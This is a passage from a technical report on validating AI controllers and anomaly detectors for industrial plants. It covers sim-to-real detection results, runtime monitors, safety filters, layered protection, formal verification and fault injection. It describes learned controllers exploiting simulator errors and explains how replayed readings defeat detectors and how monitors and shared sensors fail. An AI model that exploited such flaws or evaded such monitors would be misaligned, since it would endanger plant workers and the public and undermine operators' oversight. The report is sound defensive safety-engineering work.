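| Sensors losing precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Old readings replayed as live | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Detection rates fell very unevenly from the simulator to the sodium loop, so no single correction factor would have predicted the sodium results from the simulated ones. On the simulator, the best classical detector flagged every disturbed sample for six of the seven disturbances. Five of those results held on the sodium loop, but the detection rate for the sixth, flow oscillation, fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The best neural detector's rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10 on sensor drift and from 0.90 to 0.01 on the unstable control loop.

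These scores count samples, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an operator would miss the event. The detectors work on 30-second samples, and one that flags 10% of an hour-long disturbance still flags it about 12 times. The scores of 1.00 should also be read with care, because the best classical detector for one disturbance may not be the best for another, and operators do not know in advance which disturbance to expect. If they ran all four classical detectors, each with a 0.1% false-alarm budget, they could get up to 12 false alarms a day instead of three.

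Blakely also asked whether the detectors ranked in the same order on both processes. Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of detectors and counts how often the same one is better on both processes. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. At the 0.1% budget, with all four severity levels combined, the correlation was 0.54 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.67), and the better detector differed between the processes for roughly 22% of the pairs. With the second level alone, the average correlation over five budgets was only 0.23, which could easily be chance. Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

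A simulator might therefore help engineers shortlist detectors, but they would need plant data to find out how well any of them works. The choice of disturbances may matter more than the choice of process. When Blakely compared rankings between two disturbances on the same process, the median correlation was 0.42 on the sodium loop and 0.48 on the simulator. The median was 0.60 between the two processes for the same disturbance.

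The experiment cannot show that simulation caused the lower scores. The simulated process is a chemical plant, while the real one is a sodium loop with nearly three times as many channels, and either of these differences could also affect the scores. Feedback control is an unlikely explanation, because Blakely altered the recordings after they were made, so the controllers could not compensate.

The sodium loop's record also contains little change in operation. Of its 2,796 labelled stretches, 96.4% were steady, and none was a start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects neural networks to do relatively better in a plant that changes often, but this record has too few changes to test that. The test periods fell within the training period, so the detectors had been trained on the normal version of the data they were tested on. A plant's future data would differ more from the training data.

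The classical methods did best here, but the best deep methods did better on the distillation plant. Because the results from these two small facilities conflict, neither kind of detector is a safe default.

### Controllers that learn in a simulator

A controller changes the simulated process, whereas a detector only reads it. A controller that learns by trial and error will repeat whatever actions earned a good score, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if a simulated valve moves instantly and never wears out, training does not penalize the controller for reversing it several times a second.

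This happens even if the simulator's errors are random. Suppose training produces 1,000 candidate controllers that would all perform equally well in the plant, and each one's simulated score is off by a random amount. The controller with the best score will be the one whose score is most inflated. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The average overestimate grows as the search covers more candidates.

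A wrong delay in the simulator can be enough to make a controller fail on the real plant. Suppose a controller corrects a vessel's level at K times the error per second. The loop has a phase margin of 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, and a crossover frequency of K radians per second, so its delay margin, the longest delay it can tolerate, is 1.57/K seconds. Training in a simulator with a 5-second delay might settle on a K of 0.2, which gives a delay margin of 7.9 seconds. If the real delay is 20 seconds, the level will swing further and further from its target.

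Engineers often deal with this by varying the simulator's parameters during training, a technique that robotics researchers call domain randomisation. If the delay varies between 5 and 30 seconds, training has to produce a setting that works across that range. A K of 0.04 gives a delay margin of 39 seconds, so the loop is stable at the real delay of 20 seconds, but it corrects errors five times more slowly.

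Varying the parameters helps only if the true value lies within the chosen range. If clogging later raises the delay to 45 seconds, the loop becomes unstable again. The technique also cannot add behaviour that the model lacks. A sticking valve does not move until the command has changed by a certain amount, and no value of the delay reproduces that. Widening all the ranges to be safe would require the controller to handle plants that could never exist, which might make it too sluggish to be useful.

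*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* tested the same methods on emulated and physical heaters. The PID controller's average error was 3.6 times as large on the physical heaters as on the emulated ones, and the GPT-3.5 agents' average error was 1.7 times as large. PID control was better in both settings, so the emulator gave the right ranking, but it understated the errors on the physical heaters.

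GPT-3.5 had not learned by trial and error in the emulator, so its results do not show what happens when a controller exploits a simulator's mistakes. The emulator also paused while the agents planned, which gave them an advantage.

### Why failures carry more weight than successes

In a real plant, a controller has to cope with noise, delay, wear and many other conditions. Engineers can reject a controller that fails a fair simulator test of any one of these, but a pass shows only that it works under the tested conditions as the simulator models them.

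Ruling out a design because it fails on a simulator works best when the simulator is easier than the plant, as it usually is with clean sensors and sudden faults. A design that fails on the easier system is unlikely to work on the harder one. But a simulator can also be harder than the plant. In Blakely's experiment, the best neural detector flagged 1% of the samples with operator-like changes on the simulator and 12% on the sodium loop. A testbed can also lack a safety system that would have prevented the failure in the plant.

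The engineers therefore need to find out why the design failed. One of Blakely's detectors uses only how fast each reading changes. Adding a constant to a reading does not change the differences between consecutive samples, so the detector should be unable to detect it. When related readings shifted together in this way, the detector's area under the ROC curve on the sodium loop was 0.5, equivalent to guessing, at every level of severity. On the simulator, it was within 0.001 of that at the first three levels. At the fourth it was 0.445, which Blakely could not explain. An engineer who had seen only the first three simulated results could have worked out why the detector failed and predicted the failure on the real loop.

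Replayed readings probably defeated every detector because they are genuine readings from normal operation, like those Stuxnet played back. This is as true in a plant as in a simulator.

A success is also more credible when we know the reason for it. A detector that compares each reading with its usual level should notice a sensor frozen far from that level, and principal component analysis did so almost perfectly on the sodium loop. But this explanation doesn't cover conditions at other plants, where operators might have switched the sensor off for maintenance or the usual level might have changed with the product.

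### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator can be valid for one use and not for another, so engineers have to choose the use before they compare the simulator with the real system. For example, a model that accurately predicts the final composition of a product may not accurately predict how quickly an alarm sounds.

Werner and colleagues modelled the laboratory still, which heats a mixture in a two-litre vessel below a column 1.5 metres high. They took most of the model's parameters from measurements and adjusted a few by hand until the simulation resembled one experiment. They then simulated 114 other experiments with the same parameters, using only the starting conditions and operating settings of each. Another four experiments involved liquids that separate into layers, which the model does not cover.

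It was important to check the still's simulator against other experiments, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any single run, and that match is little evidence that it will predict the next one. The simulator passed this check fairly well. It predicted compositions well under different conditions and accurately reproduced the effect of a change in heating.

The simulator was less accurate on timing and pressure. In the run used for calibration, changes moved up the column faster in the simulation than in the real still. When the researchers changed how much liquid flowed back into the column, the simulator underestimated the response. Its largest errors came in a test where the pressure changed, mainly because the model did not include the pressure controller.

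This simulator could be useful for generating examples of heating faults. Engineers would have to correct its timing or allow for the error before using it to test how soon a detector flags a fault. Tests with pressure faults would need a model of the pressure controller.

The purpose also determines how accurate the simulator has to be. Suppose operators need 60 seconds to prevent an overflow, and the simulator predicts that an alarm will give them 90. If comparisons with the plant have shown timing errors of up to 20 seconds, the operators still have enough time. If the errors reach 40 seconds, the operators could have only 50 seconds, so the test doesn't show whether the alarm comes early enough. Engineers should set the largest acceptable error before they make the comparison, or they may be tempted to accept whatever error they find.

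A validation report should also list what the simulator leaves out. Of the 71 confirmed anomalies in the experiments, Werner and colleagues could simulate 36, so a detector tested only on the simulated anomalies would not have been tested on the other 35. Most of the 36 came from changes to settings such as heating and pressure, and the rest included foaming, sensor noise and sensor drift. The researchers chose which anomalies to induce, so the simulator may cover a different share of the faults in a working still.

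Engineers also have to repeat the comparison when the plant changes, because a new pump or product can take the plant outside the conditions in which they checked the model. A learned controller can also take the plant outside those conditions by operating it in ways no human operator would.

The most direct way to check whether a detector's simulator results hold on a real plant is to run the same detector on simulated and real versions of the same experiment. Werner and colleagues made this possible by publishing their simulations alongside the measurements, but they left the detector tests for later work. Because both versions would involve the same process, the difference in scores would reflect the simulator's shortcomings and not a change in chemistry or equipment.

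## Independent safety layers and fallback control

No practical test can show that the AI component in the invented tank system will almost never choose a dangerous set-point. Engineers can avoid needing that proof by limiting what the AI can do and adding simpler equipment to keep its mistakes from causing an accident. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for systems of this kind, describes the purpose of this approach as constraining the learned controller's authority, not making the controller fully verifiable. The safety claim rests on parts such as a float switch, a valve and a short program, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a neural network.

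### Five layers around the tank

Suppose the tank is three metres deep and its usual set-point is two metres. With the inlet wide open and the outlet shut, the level rises 5 centimetres a minute, so the tank overflows after 20 minutes.

| Layer | On the tank | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded set-point | The PLC accepts targets only between 1.6 and 2.4 m | PLC, level sensor, inlet valve |
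| Interlock | The PLC shuts the inlet valve at 2.6 m | PLC, level sensor, inlet valve |
| Alarm and operator | An alarm sounds at 2.7 m and an operator shuts a hand valve | Alarm, operator, enough time |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate switch at 2.9 m shuts a second valve | Its own switch, logic and valve |
| Physical relief | A pipe just below the rim carries excess water to a drain | A clear pipe of the right size |

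A PLC can check in one line of code that the AI's set-points stay within a permitted range, and the check works the same way whether the AI has misread a sensor, crashed or come under an attacker's control. HSE, the British safety regulator, separates a plant's normal operating limits, where process control keeps it, from its wider safe operating limits, which the protection systems enforce. The AI's permitted range should lie within the normal limits.

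An interlock blocks or forces an action when a measurement crosses a limit. *Liquid Handling of the JUNO Experiment* (2025) describes one used on real equipment without AI. Engineers filled a neutrino detector's acrylic vessel with one liquid while draining water from it, and kept the level within 20 centimetres of its expected value. They checked the level readings against four more gauges and independent floats. An interlock acted if the difference across the vessel wall neared a limit taken from a structural analysis.

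**Alarms and operators.** Training material from Purdue University counts an operator as a layer only if the alarm sounds where someone is always present, the operator has procedures and training for it, and about 20 minutes remain before the hazard. On the tank, the alarm at 2.7 metres leaves only six minutes if the level is rising at full speed. To leave 20 minutes, it would have to sound at two metres, which is the normal level. The operator is therefore a useful layer against slow faults, which raise the level by at most 1.5 centimetres a minute, but not against faster ones. The *RISK* experiments typically left only a few seconds, so an operator would not count as a layer there.

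The safety instrumented system's separate switch and the overflow pipe both respond to high water whatever its cause, so they work even when nobody foresaw the cause. The pipe, which provides physical relief, also needs no power or software. Neither protects against an empty tank, which would need its own safety layers.

### Demands and hazardous events

If the layers are independent, a short formula gives the frequency of accidents:

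hazard frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

With several layers in a row, engineers multiply by the failure probability of each.

The 72-hour run had no failures, but it cannot rule out a rate of 0.042 failures an hour, or about 365 a year. If each of those failures sends the level towards the rim, a protective layer that fails once in 100 demands would still allow about 3.6 hazardous events a year. With only one demand a year, the same layer would allow 0.01 events a year, or one a century. Supporting that lower demand rate by testing alone would take three years of operation without a failure.

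The multiplication treats each demand as a fresh 1% chance of failure. Hardware seldom behaves like that, because a valve that has seized stays seized until someone finds it. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a single protective function that fails in this way:

hazard frequency = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here λ is the function's own rate of dangerous failures, D is the demand rate and T is the time between proof tests, which look for hidden faults. When demands are rare, the average probability of failure on demand is λT/2, because a test finds a hidden fault, on average, half an interval after it arises. With yearly tests and an average probability of 0.01, λ is 0.02 per year.

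| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year if each demand fails independently | Hazardous events a year if a failed part stays failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 365 | 3.6 | 0.02 |

In the last column, the hazard frequency levels off at 0.02 a year, or one accident in 50 years. If someone repairs the safety function after every accident, each breakdown can lead to at most one accident. The AI's reliability then hardly matters, because the accident rate would be the same whether the AI sent the tank towards overflow every day or every hour.

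That would be a very strong argument for this kind of design, but the argument depends on why the protection fails. Suppose the second valve has no fault but closes too slowly for one demand in 100, when the inflow is unusually fast. Each fast inflow then causes an overflow, no repair prevents the next one, and the correct rate is 3.6 events a year. An AI component makes such failures more likely than an ordinary controller does, because it may bring the plant into conditions that the protection's designers never analysed. Daily demands also wear out the valve, so λ may rise.

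### What IEC 61511 allows

IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems, classes a safety function as low-demand if it acts no more than once a year. For functions that act more often, the first edition (IEC, 2003) advises engineers to use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure on demand. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) reports that the standard now permits either measure for these functions and gives no guidance on choosing between them.

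The choice of measure can change the design. King describes a vessel in a flare system where gas pressure triggered the protection about 22 times a year. Multiplying demands by failure probability suggested that the function needed SIL 2, but the correct calculation required only SIL 1. Lundteigen and colleagues worked through a similar vessel with 20 demands a year and found that the probability measure would require about 36 proof tests a year, which they considered unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment.

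Kenexis, in its clause-by-clause podcast on the standard, calls the one-year limit technically wrong because the limit should be based on how often demands arrive compared with tests. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* uses both measures, restricting the λT/2 formula to functions with no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per proof test.

The standard also limits how much risk reduction engineers can credit to the ordinary control system, meaning the PLCs and other equipment that run the process. They can claim a factor of 10 at most unless they build the system to the safety standard. The 2003 edition required a factor below 10. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), a later edition, expanded these rules. According to Kenexis, the control system can provide up to two protective layers if it did not cause the problem, but only one if it did. A hot backup controller,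 which takes over when the main one fails, does not count as independent because the two share firmware and other parts.

A bad set-point from the AI reaches the tank through the PLC, so a cautious engineer would class it as a control-system failure and take credit for either the interlock or the alarm, but not both. With the full factor of 10, the 365 demands a year fall to about 36 at the separate switch, still far above the low-demand limit of one a year. Getting the figure down to that limit would require 109 days of testing without a failure, even if the testbed represented the plant perfectly.

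Engineers also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Many companies therefore enter 0.1 failures a year in their calculations without studying the particular control loop. Kenexis reports frequent complaints that the limit is too pessimistic for a control loop, since it implies about ten failures a year in a plant with 100 loops. Using the 0.1 figure without further study is defensible for a familiar type of loop, but it would be a mistake for a new AI component, which has no comparable record.

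### The Simplex arrangement

If the AI moves the inlet valve itself, a bound on the set-point no longer helps, but engineers can use the Simplex architecture instead. Its best-known statement is Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update running software.

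It works as follows:

1. The advanced controller, here the AI, proposes a valve position.
2. A backup controller stands ready. It is simple enough for engineers to check completely, and on the tank it only shuts the inlet.
3. A runtime monitor reads the level and decides which controller moves the valve.
4. The monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still recover, which is well before the level becomes dangerous.
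5. The AI gets control back only after the level has fallen and someone has looked into the cause.

We calculate the switching level in the fourth step by working backwards from the level the backup should keep the water below. Suppose that is 2.9 metres, where the separate switch trips. Shutting the inlet takes two minutes, during which the water can rise 10 centimetres. The sensor may read 5 centimetres too low, and the water can rise another 5 centimetres between the monitor's once-a-minute checks. These margins total 20 centimetres, so the monitor has to switch at a reading of 2.7 metres.

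This calculation depends on the tank, the valve and the sensor but not on how the AI works, so engineers can replace or retrain the model without repeating it. A cautious estimate of any of the three lowers the switching level and reduces the AI's operating range. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to recover some of that range on mobile robots. They calculated which states a backup could recover from in the current conditions while the robot was running, and they allowed switching between several backups. They report that the robots stayed safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving. This supports the method, but many chemical processes cannot be stopped within seconds, as a robot usually can.

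Stopping may not be safe. According to IEC's 2003 edition, some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. For example, the backup for a reactor that needs cooling has to be a working controller with power, sensors and pumps.

### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor replaces the AI's command completely. A safety filter changes it as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

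dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The closer the process is to its limit, the more slowly it may approach.

For the tank, h is the distance between the level and 2.9 metres. With α at 0.1 per minute, the rule becomes

permitted rise per minute = 0.1 × (2.9 − level)

The filter limits the rise in any minute to about a tenth of the gap between the level and its limit, so the level can approach the limit but not pass it. At 2.4 metres, the filter allows a rise of 5 centimetres a minute. The level cannot rise faster than that, so the filter never intervenes below 2.4 metres. At 2.7 metres, it allows 2 centimetres a minute. If the AI's command would raise the level by 5 centimetres in a minute, the filter closes the valve just far enough to reduce the rise to 2. At 2.9 metres, it allows no rise.

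The filter needs an estimate of the outflow from the tank to convert a permitted rise into a valve position. If it overestimates the outflow, so that the level always rises 1 centimetre a minute faster than calculated, the water can reach the rim of the tank at 3.0 metres. If engineers know that the error never exceeds this amount, they can keep the level from passing 2.9 metres by setting the filter's limit at 2.8. The inequality is proved only for the model, so engineers have to base this margin on measurements of how far the real tank departs from it.

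*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) takes an approach closer to Simplex. Before each command, the filter searches for a path that would return the system to a known set of safe states afterwards. If it finds one, the command goes through unchanged. This can leave the AI more freedom, but the filter must finish the search before the command is due, so the safety claim depends partly on its worst-case running time.

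Some of the process examples in this research are very small. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes three connected water tanks, each with a cross-section of 150 square centimetres and a level that must stay between 12 and 30 centimetres. If a filter kept such tanks within their limits for half an hour, the zero-failure bound would still be about six breaches an hour. The mathematics behind a filter is much better evidence that it works than a run this short, as long as someone has checked the model.

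### How the layers fail

Safety layers that share a part are more likely to fail together. Suppose the tank's alarm fails on 10% of demands and the automatic cut-off on 1%. If these failures are independent, both layers fail on one demand in 1,000. But if both use the same level sensor, and that sensor accounts for half of the cut-off's failures, both fail on about 5.5 demands in 1,000.

The effect is worse if the same sensor also causes the demand. When the sensor sticks at 1.8 metres, the AI and the PLC keep filling the tank, and the interlock, the alarm and the Simplex monitor all read 1.8 metres while the tank overflows. If one demand in ten starts this way, at least one in ten gets past every layer that uses the sensor, however reliable their other components are.

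Duplicating the equipment helps only partly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that replicated computers remain vulnerable to design faults they share, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Kenexis gives the physical example of two flow meters with separate connections to a pipe, which can both clog because the same fluid runs through them. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a petrol tank's gauge stuck and its separate high-level switch failed to work. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The disaster led to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a study of how fuel depots do calculations like those above.

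Separate sensors and valves do not protect against a wrong number that two designers copied from the same data sheet. Here, both layers were designed for the tank's old filling rate. If someone adds a pump and the tank now fills at 10 centimetres a minute, the monitor still switches at 2.7 metres. Its next check may come a minute after the level passes that point, and the valve then takes two more minutes to close, so the level can reach 3.0 metres. The separate switch should act at 2.9 metres, but it now has one minute to shut its valve instead of two.

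A correct recovery can begin too late to work, as it often did in *RISK*. A monitor that switches to the fallback at an ordinary alarm level may also act too late, because engineers usually choose alarm levels for normal disturbances. The switching level has to leave enough time for recovery even when the AI drives the process toward an unsafe state as fast as it can.

If the AI gets control back as soon as the level falls below 2.7 metres, it may refill the tank at once and trip the monitor again. At one cycle every five minutes, the valve would make 288 unplanned closures a day. Jäger and colleagues point out that filters can also chatter, making rapid small corrections near the limit. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) reports that, in a collision-avoidance simulation, a filter that looks ahead cut the average intervention effort by about half over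 100 starting conditions by making some corrections early.

Frequent shutdowns also tempt operators to switch the protection off, particularly if restarting is slow. Kenexis describes how some refineries handle this with fired heaters, whose tubes can burst if the liquid in them stops flowing. Putting out the flame is safe but means a long restart, so the ordinary control system first turns the flame down to a minimum. The safety system puts it out only if the flow does not return in time. An AI component could have a similar intermediate fallback, such as a PID controller with a fixed set-point.

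An AI can create hazards while staying inside its permitted limits. A level of 1.6 metres is within the AI's range and cannot cause an overflow. But if the tank also holds water while chlorine disinfects it, a low level during heavy demand could send out unsafe water without triggering any safety layer. States that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. IEC's 2003 edition requires designers to list such cases and gives the example of several vessels releasing gas to one flare at the same time. An AI that optimises a whole site could cause this while keeping each unit within its own limits. Someone has to identify these hazards before any layer can protect against them.

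Engineers often assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. If the AI handles disturbances for a year, operators get little practice, and the problems that reach them are the ones it could not solve. If they then fail half the time, the calculated frequency of a hazard that their response should prevent is five times higher, even though the equipment has not changed. Where a safety instrumented system relies on a human action, IEC's 2003 edition requires designers to account for that action's reliability in their calculations. For a plant with AI control, that figure should come from drills with operators who have worked alongside the AI for months.

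### Useful testbed experiments

Testbeds are better suited to testing these protective layers than to proving the AI reliable. Experimenters can disconnect the AI and send the worst outputs they can think of, such as a valve stuck open, rapid switching, replayed commands or no output at all. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did something similar on a simulated four-tank system, where one test input switched between zero and a fixed value regardless of the tank levels.

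The main result to report is the number of failed takeovers, in which the level passed 2.9 metres although the monitor or filter should have prevented it. By the formula for successes in a row, 299 takeovers without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 100, and a fast simulation can run them in about an hour. The takeovers need to start from different levels and flows to count as separate tests. A search for the worst sequence of commands, like the one in *RISK*, would be a more demanding test than random inputs.

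Pass rates don't show how close each takeover came to failing, so a report should also give the highest level reached and the time left. It should count unnecessary takeovers as well, because a monitor that never lets the AI act would have a perfect safety record.

A good protective layer can also make a bad controller look safe. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), a study of heating and ventilation control in buildings, calls safety filters an "evaluation hazard" for this reason. It recommends reporting how often the controller's commands would have broken the limits without the filter, and running a stress test with the last safeguard turned off. On the tank, that frequency is an estimate of the demand rate, which the hazard calculation requires anyway. The stress test is acceptable on a testbed but would be reckless in a working plant.

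The simplest way to test whether safety layers are independent is to freeze one level sensor and record which layers still act. If the interlock, alarm and cut-off all fail to respond, they share the sensor, and engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities to estimate the chance that all three fail. Engineers can repeat the test for each power supply, network switch and valve. If the testbed lacks the plant's real safety instrumented system, they have to run these tests on the plant's own equipment before the AI gets control.

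## Hazard analysis, verification and staged trials

A low water level in the tank gives the chlorine too little time to disinfect the water, but a testbed will show this only if someone thinks to measure the contact time. Engineers therefore need a hazard analysis before they choose their tests.

### From hazards to a list of tests

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to find unsafe commands, including those that a system gives when every part works as designed. They first name the losses they want to prevent, which for the tank are harm to people and an interrupted water supply. They then list the hazards, or states that can lead to a loss, such as water above the rim or water that leaves before the chlorine has disinfected it. Next they draw the control loop, in which operators supervise the AI, the AI sends a target level to the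 PLC, the PLC moves the inlet valve, and sensors report the result. For each command in the loop, they ask when it would be unsafe for the command to be missing, wrong, mistimed or held too long.

Whether a target level is safe often depends on the circumstances. Suppose water needs 45 minutes of contact with chlorine, and demand at the morning peak draws the equivalent of 4 centimetres of depth from the tank each minute. Ignoring mixing, water then spends 50 minutes in the tank at a level of two metres, but only 40 minutes at 1.6 metres, the lowest target the PLC accepts. The 1.6-metre target is safe at night, when demand is lower, but unsafe at the morning peak.

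| Problem | Unsafe command | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The AI sends no new target before the peak, so the night's 1.6 m stays in force | The AI crashed and the PLC kept the last value | Stop the AI at night, then run the peak |
| Wrong | The AI lowers the target to 1.6 m during the peak | A flow meter shows half the real outflow | Halve the flow reading |
| Mistimed | The AI raises the target after the peak has begun | A slow data link | Delay the AI's output by 5, 20 and 60 minutes |
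| Held too long | The PLC keeps the inlet open after the level passes the target | The level sensor has frozen | Freeze the sensor while the tank fills |

Lateness matters because the tank refills slowly during the peak. Even with the inlet wide open, the level rises only 1 centimetre a minute, so it takes 20 minutes to get from 1.6 metres to the 1.8 metres required for chlorination. The analysis also suggests a better design, in which the PLC raises its lower limit for the target as the outflow increases.

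Blakely derived all nine disturbances in the sodium-loop study from control flaws identified in an STPA of the facility. The analysis used a version of the method that also covers compromised controllers and sensors. Two of the nine disturbances could not run on the simulated chemical plant because it lacked the necessary instruments, so the hazard analysis exposed a gap in the simulator before anyone scored a detector.

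STPA does not estimate how often an unsafe command will occur, and analysts can overlook some unsafe commands. Tests derived from it still have an advantage over tests of faults chosen for convenience, because readers can see which hazard each test addresses and which hazards are untested.

### Proving a property of a neural controller

Testing a controller at 1,000 water levels leaves the levels in between untested. Formal verification can cover them all with a mathematical proof. Engineers state a property that the controller's output must have and a region of inputs over which it must hold. A program then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, though sometimes it can do neither.

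Suppose a tiny neural network moves the tank's inlet valve directly. Its first unit, A, is the height of the water above 2.4 metres, in tenths of a metre, or zero if the water is lower. The second, B, is the same for 2.6 metres. The network combines them:

valve opening in per cent = 60 − 20A + 10B

The valve is 60% open at a level of 2.4 metres, 20% open at 2.6 and shut at 2.8. The engineers want to prove that it is never more than 50% open between 2.5 and 2.8 metres.

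Bound propagation carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Over this region, A lies between 1 and 4, and B between 0 and 2. The largest opening these ranges permit is 60 − 20 × 1 + 10 × 2, or 60%, so the property remains unproven. But that figure combines the lowest A, which occurs at 2.5 metres, with the highest B, which occurs at 2.8, and the water cannot be at both levels at once. The program therefore splits the region at 2.6 metres and repeats the calculation for each part. The upper bound is 40% in both, which proves the property.

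This proof concerns a single output, while reachability analysis follows the controller and a model of the plant through time. Suppose the outlet is shut, and an opening of 40% raises the water in the tank by 2 centimetres a minute and an opening of 20% by 1. If the water starts anywhere between 2.50 and 2.60 metres, a simple calculation adds the slowest rise to the lowest level and the fastest rise to the highest, giving a range of 2.51 to 2.62 metres after a minute. The real range is 2.52 to 2.61, because the lowest water rises fastest. After two minutes, the calculated range is 12 centimetres wide and the real one only 8. If the calculated range crosses a limit that the real range never reaches, the analysis is inconclusive even though the controller is safe.

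More precise methods track how each step depends on the last, but they need more computing. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis to reduce the computing needed. It describes how precise methods scale poorly as the number of variables grows. If an analysis divided each variable's range into ten slices, two variables would give 100 combinations and 12 would give a trillion.

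*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six verification tools on 12 standard problems, none with more than 12 state variables or 50 time steps. In eight of the problems, the property being checked is true, and the researchers' own tool proved it in six. No tool solved the other two. One models a drone with 12 state variables, but the other models a spacecraft docking with only four, so size is not the only obstacle. Even the simulated Tennessee Eastman process is much larger than any of these problems.

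Verifiers can handle much larger networks when no plant is involved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the test problems. The networks in the two problems on control-system stability and safety have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters. A report that a verifier "scales to millions of parameters" therefore does not mean that it can verify a controller of that size in a closed loop.

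A reachability proof also covers only the modelled plant. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete time steps, so their proofs do not automatically apply between the steps. In the competition's smallest control problem, the model of the drone is a small neural network trained to approximate its motion. If a new pump doubled the tank's filling rate, the 50% proof would still hold because it concerns only the network, but the ranges calculated for the water level would no longer be valid.

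Computers round numbers, so a network's computed output can differ from the exact mathematical result. Ladner and colleagues explain that a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network. The competition used to allow a small tolerance, under which two tools could give contradictory answers and both be correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs and no longer let a borderline counterexample overturn another tool's proof. A simple precaution for a plant is to prove a stricter limit than the process needs, such as 49% instead of 50%.

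### Fault injection and rare failures

Many faults are too complicated to analyse by proof, so engineers inject them into a simulation or a hardware test. For example, engineers can add noise to a sensor reading, delay a command or make a valve stick. Random testing that follows the plant's operational profile estimates how often the system fails in use, but it seldom reaches unusual conditions. Fault injection shows what happens in those conditions, but not how often they arise.

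Engineers also need to check how much of the operating envelope (the permitted range of conditions) their tests cover. Suppose they pick five values each for water level, outflow, sensor error, command delay and valve wear. Testing every combination takes 3,125 runs, or about ten hours at 12 seconds each. If runs take too long for that, engineers can choose 25 that include every pair of values from any two variables. These would expose a failure that requires only a worn valve and a long delay, but could miss one that also requires a high outflow.

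Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often than they occur in operation, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to correct for this. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves an unusually fast inflow, and the controller fails on 5% of those demands and no others. Its true failure probability is then 5 in 100,000 per demand, and engineers who run 10,000 random tests have a 61% chance of seeing no failure.

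If testers use a fast inflow in half of the 10,000 tests, they should see about 250 failures. Fast inflows are 500 times as common in the test as in the plant, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 0.5 failures in 10,000 demands, which is the true value, with a typical error of about 6%. Random testing would need five million demands to reach the same precision.

The correction relies on knowing how common fast inflows are. If the plant has ten times more than the engineers assumed, its failure probability is ten times higher, and no testbed result would reveal the mistake. The method can also be unstable when the engineers guessed the cause of failure wrongly. In this example, each normal test counts as about two tests, so a single failure among them would make the estimate five times as large.

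Testers can search for the conditions that cause failures when these aren't known in advance. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process. They introduced noise, delay, drift and sticking valves. Their search concentrates on the boundary between conditions where a controller fails and conditions where it doesn't, and gives extra weight to conditions that are likely in use. It needed 152 runs per controller, compared with 400 for grid or random testing.

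The search deliberately collects near-failures, so Jang and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate from its results how often a controller would fail in use. They calibrated this model on 500 other controllers, using new scenarios from an assumed mix of 70% normal and 30% stressed conditions. The method approves a controller, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant. In the simulations, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method.

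The paper also guarantees at most a 10% chance that the method approves an unsafe controller, meaning one that fails in more than 5% of scenarios. The 10% is an average over many controllers, so if the method approved only half of them, a fifth of those approved could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that a new controller comes from the same population as the 500, which would be false if a company submitted only its best performer.

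A failure in this study is a low overall score, not necessarily an accident. Still, a papermaking run lasts eight hours, so a controller that failed in 5% of such runs would fail about once a week in continuous operation. Test evidence at this level is useful for rejecting controllers but far too weak to justify replacing a safety layer.

### Six stages of trial

After these tests, engineers can give the AI more influence over the plant in stages. They should write down the criteria for each stage beforehand. The table gives possible criteria for the tank.

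| Stage | Enter when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The hazard analysis has produced tests with pass marks | The AI fails any of them |
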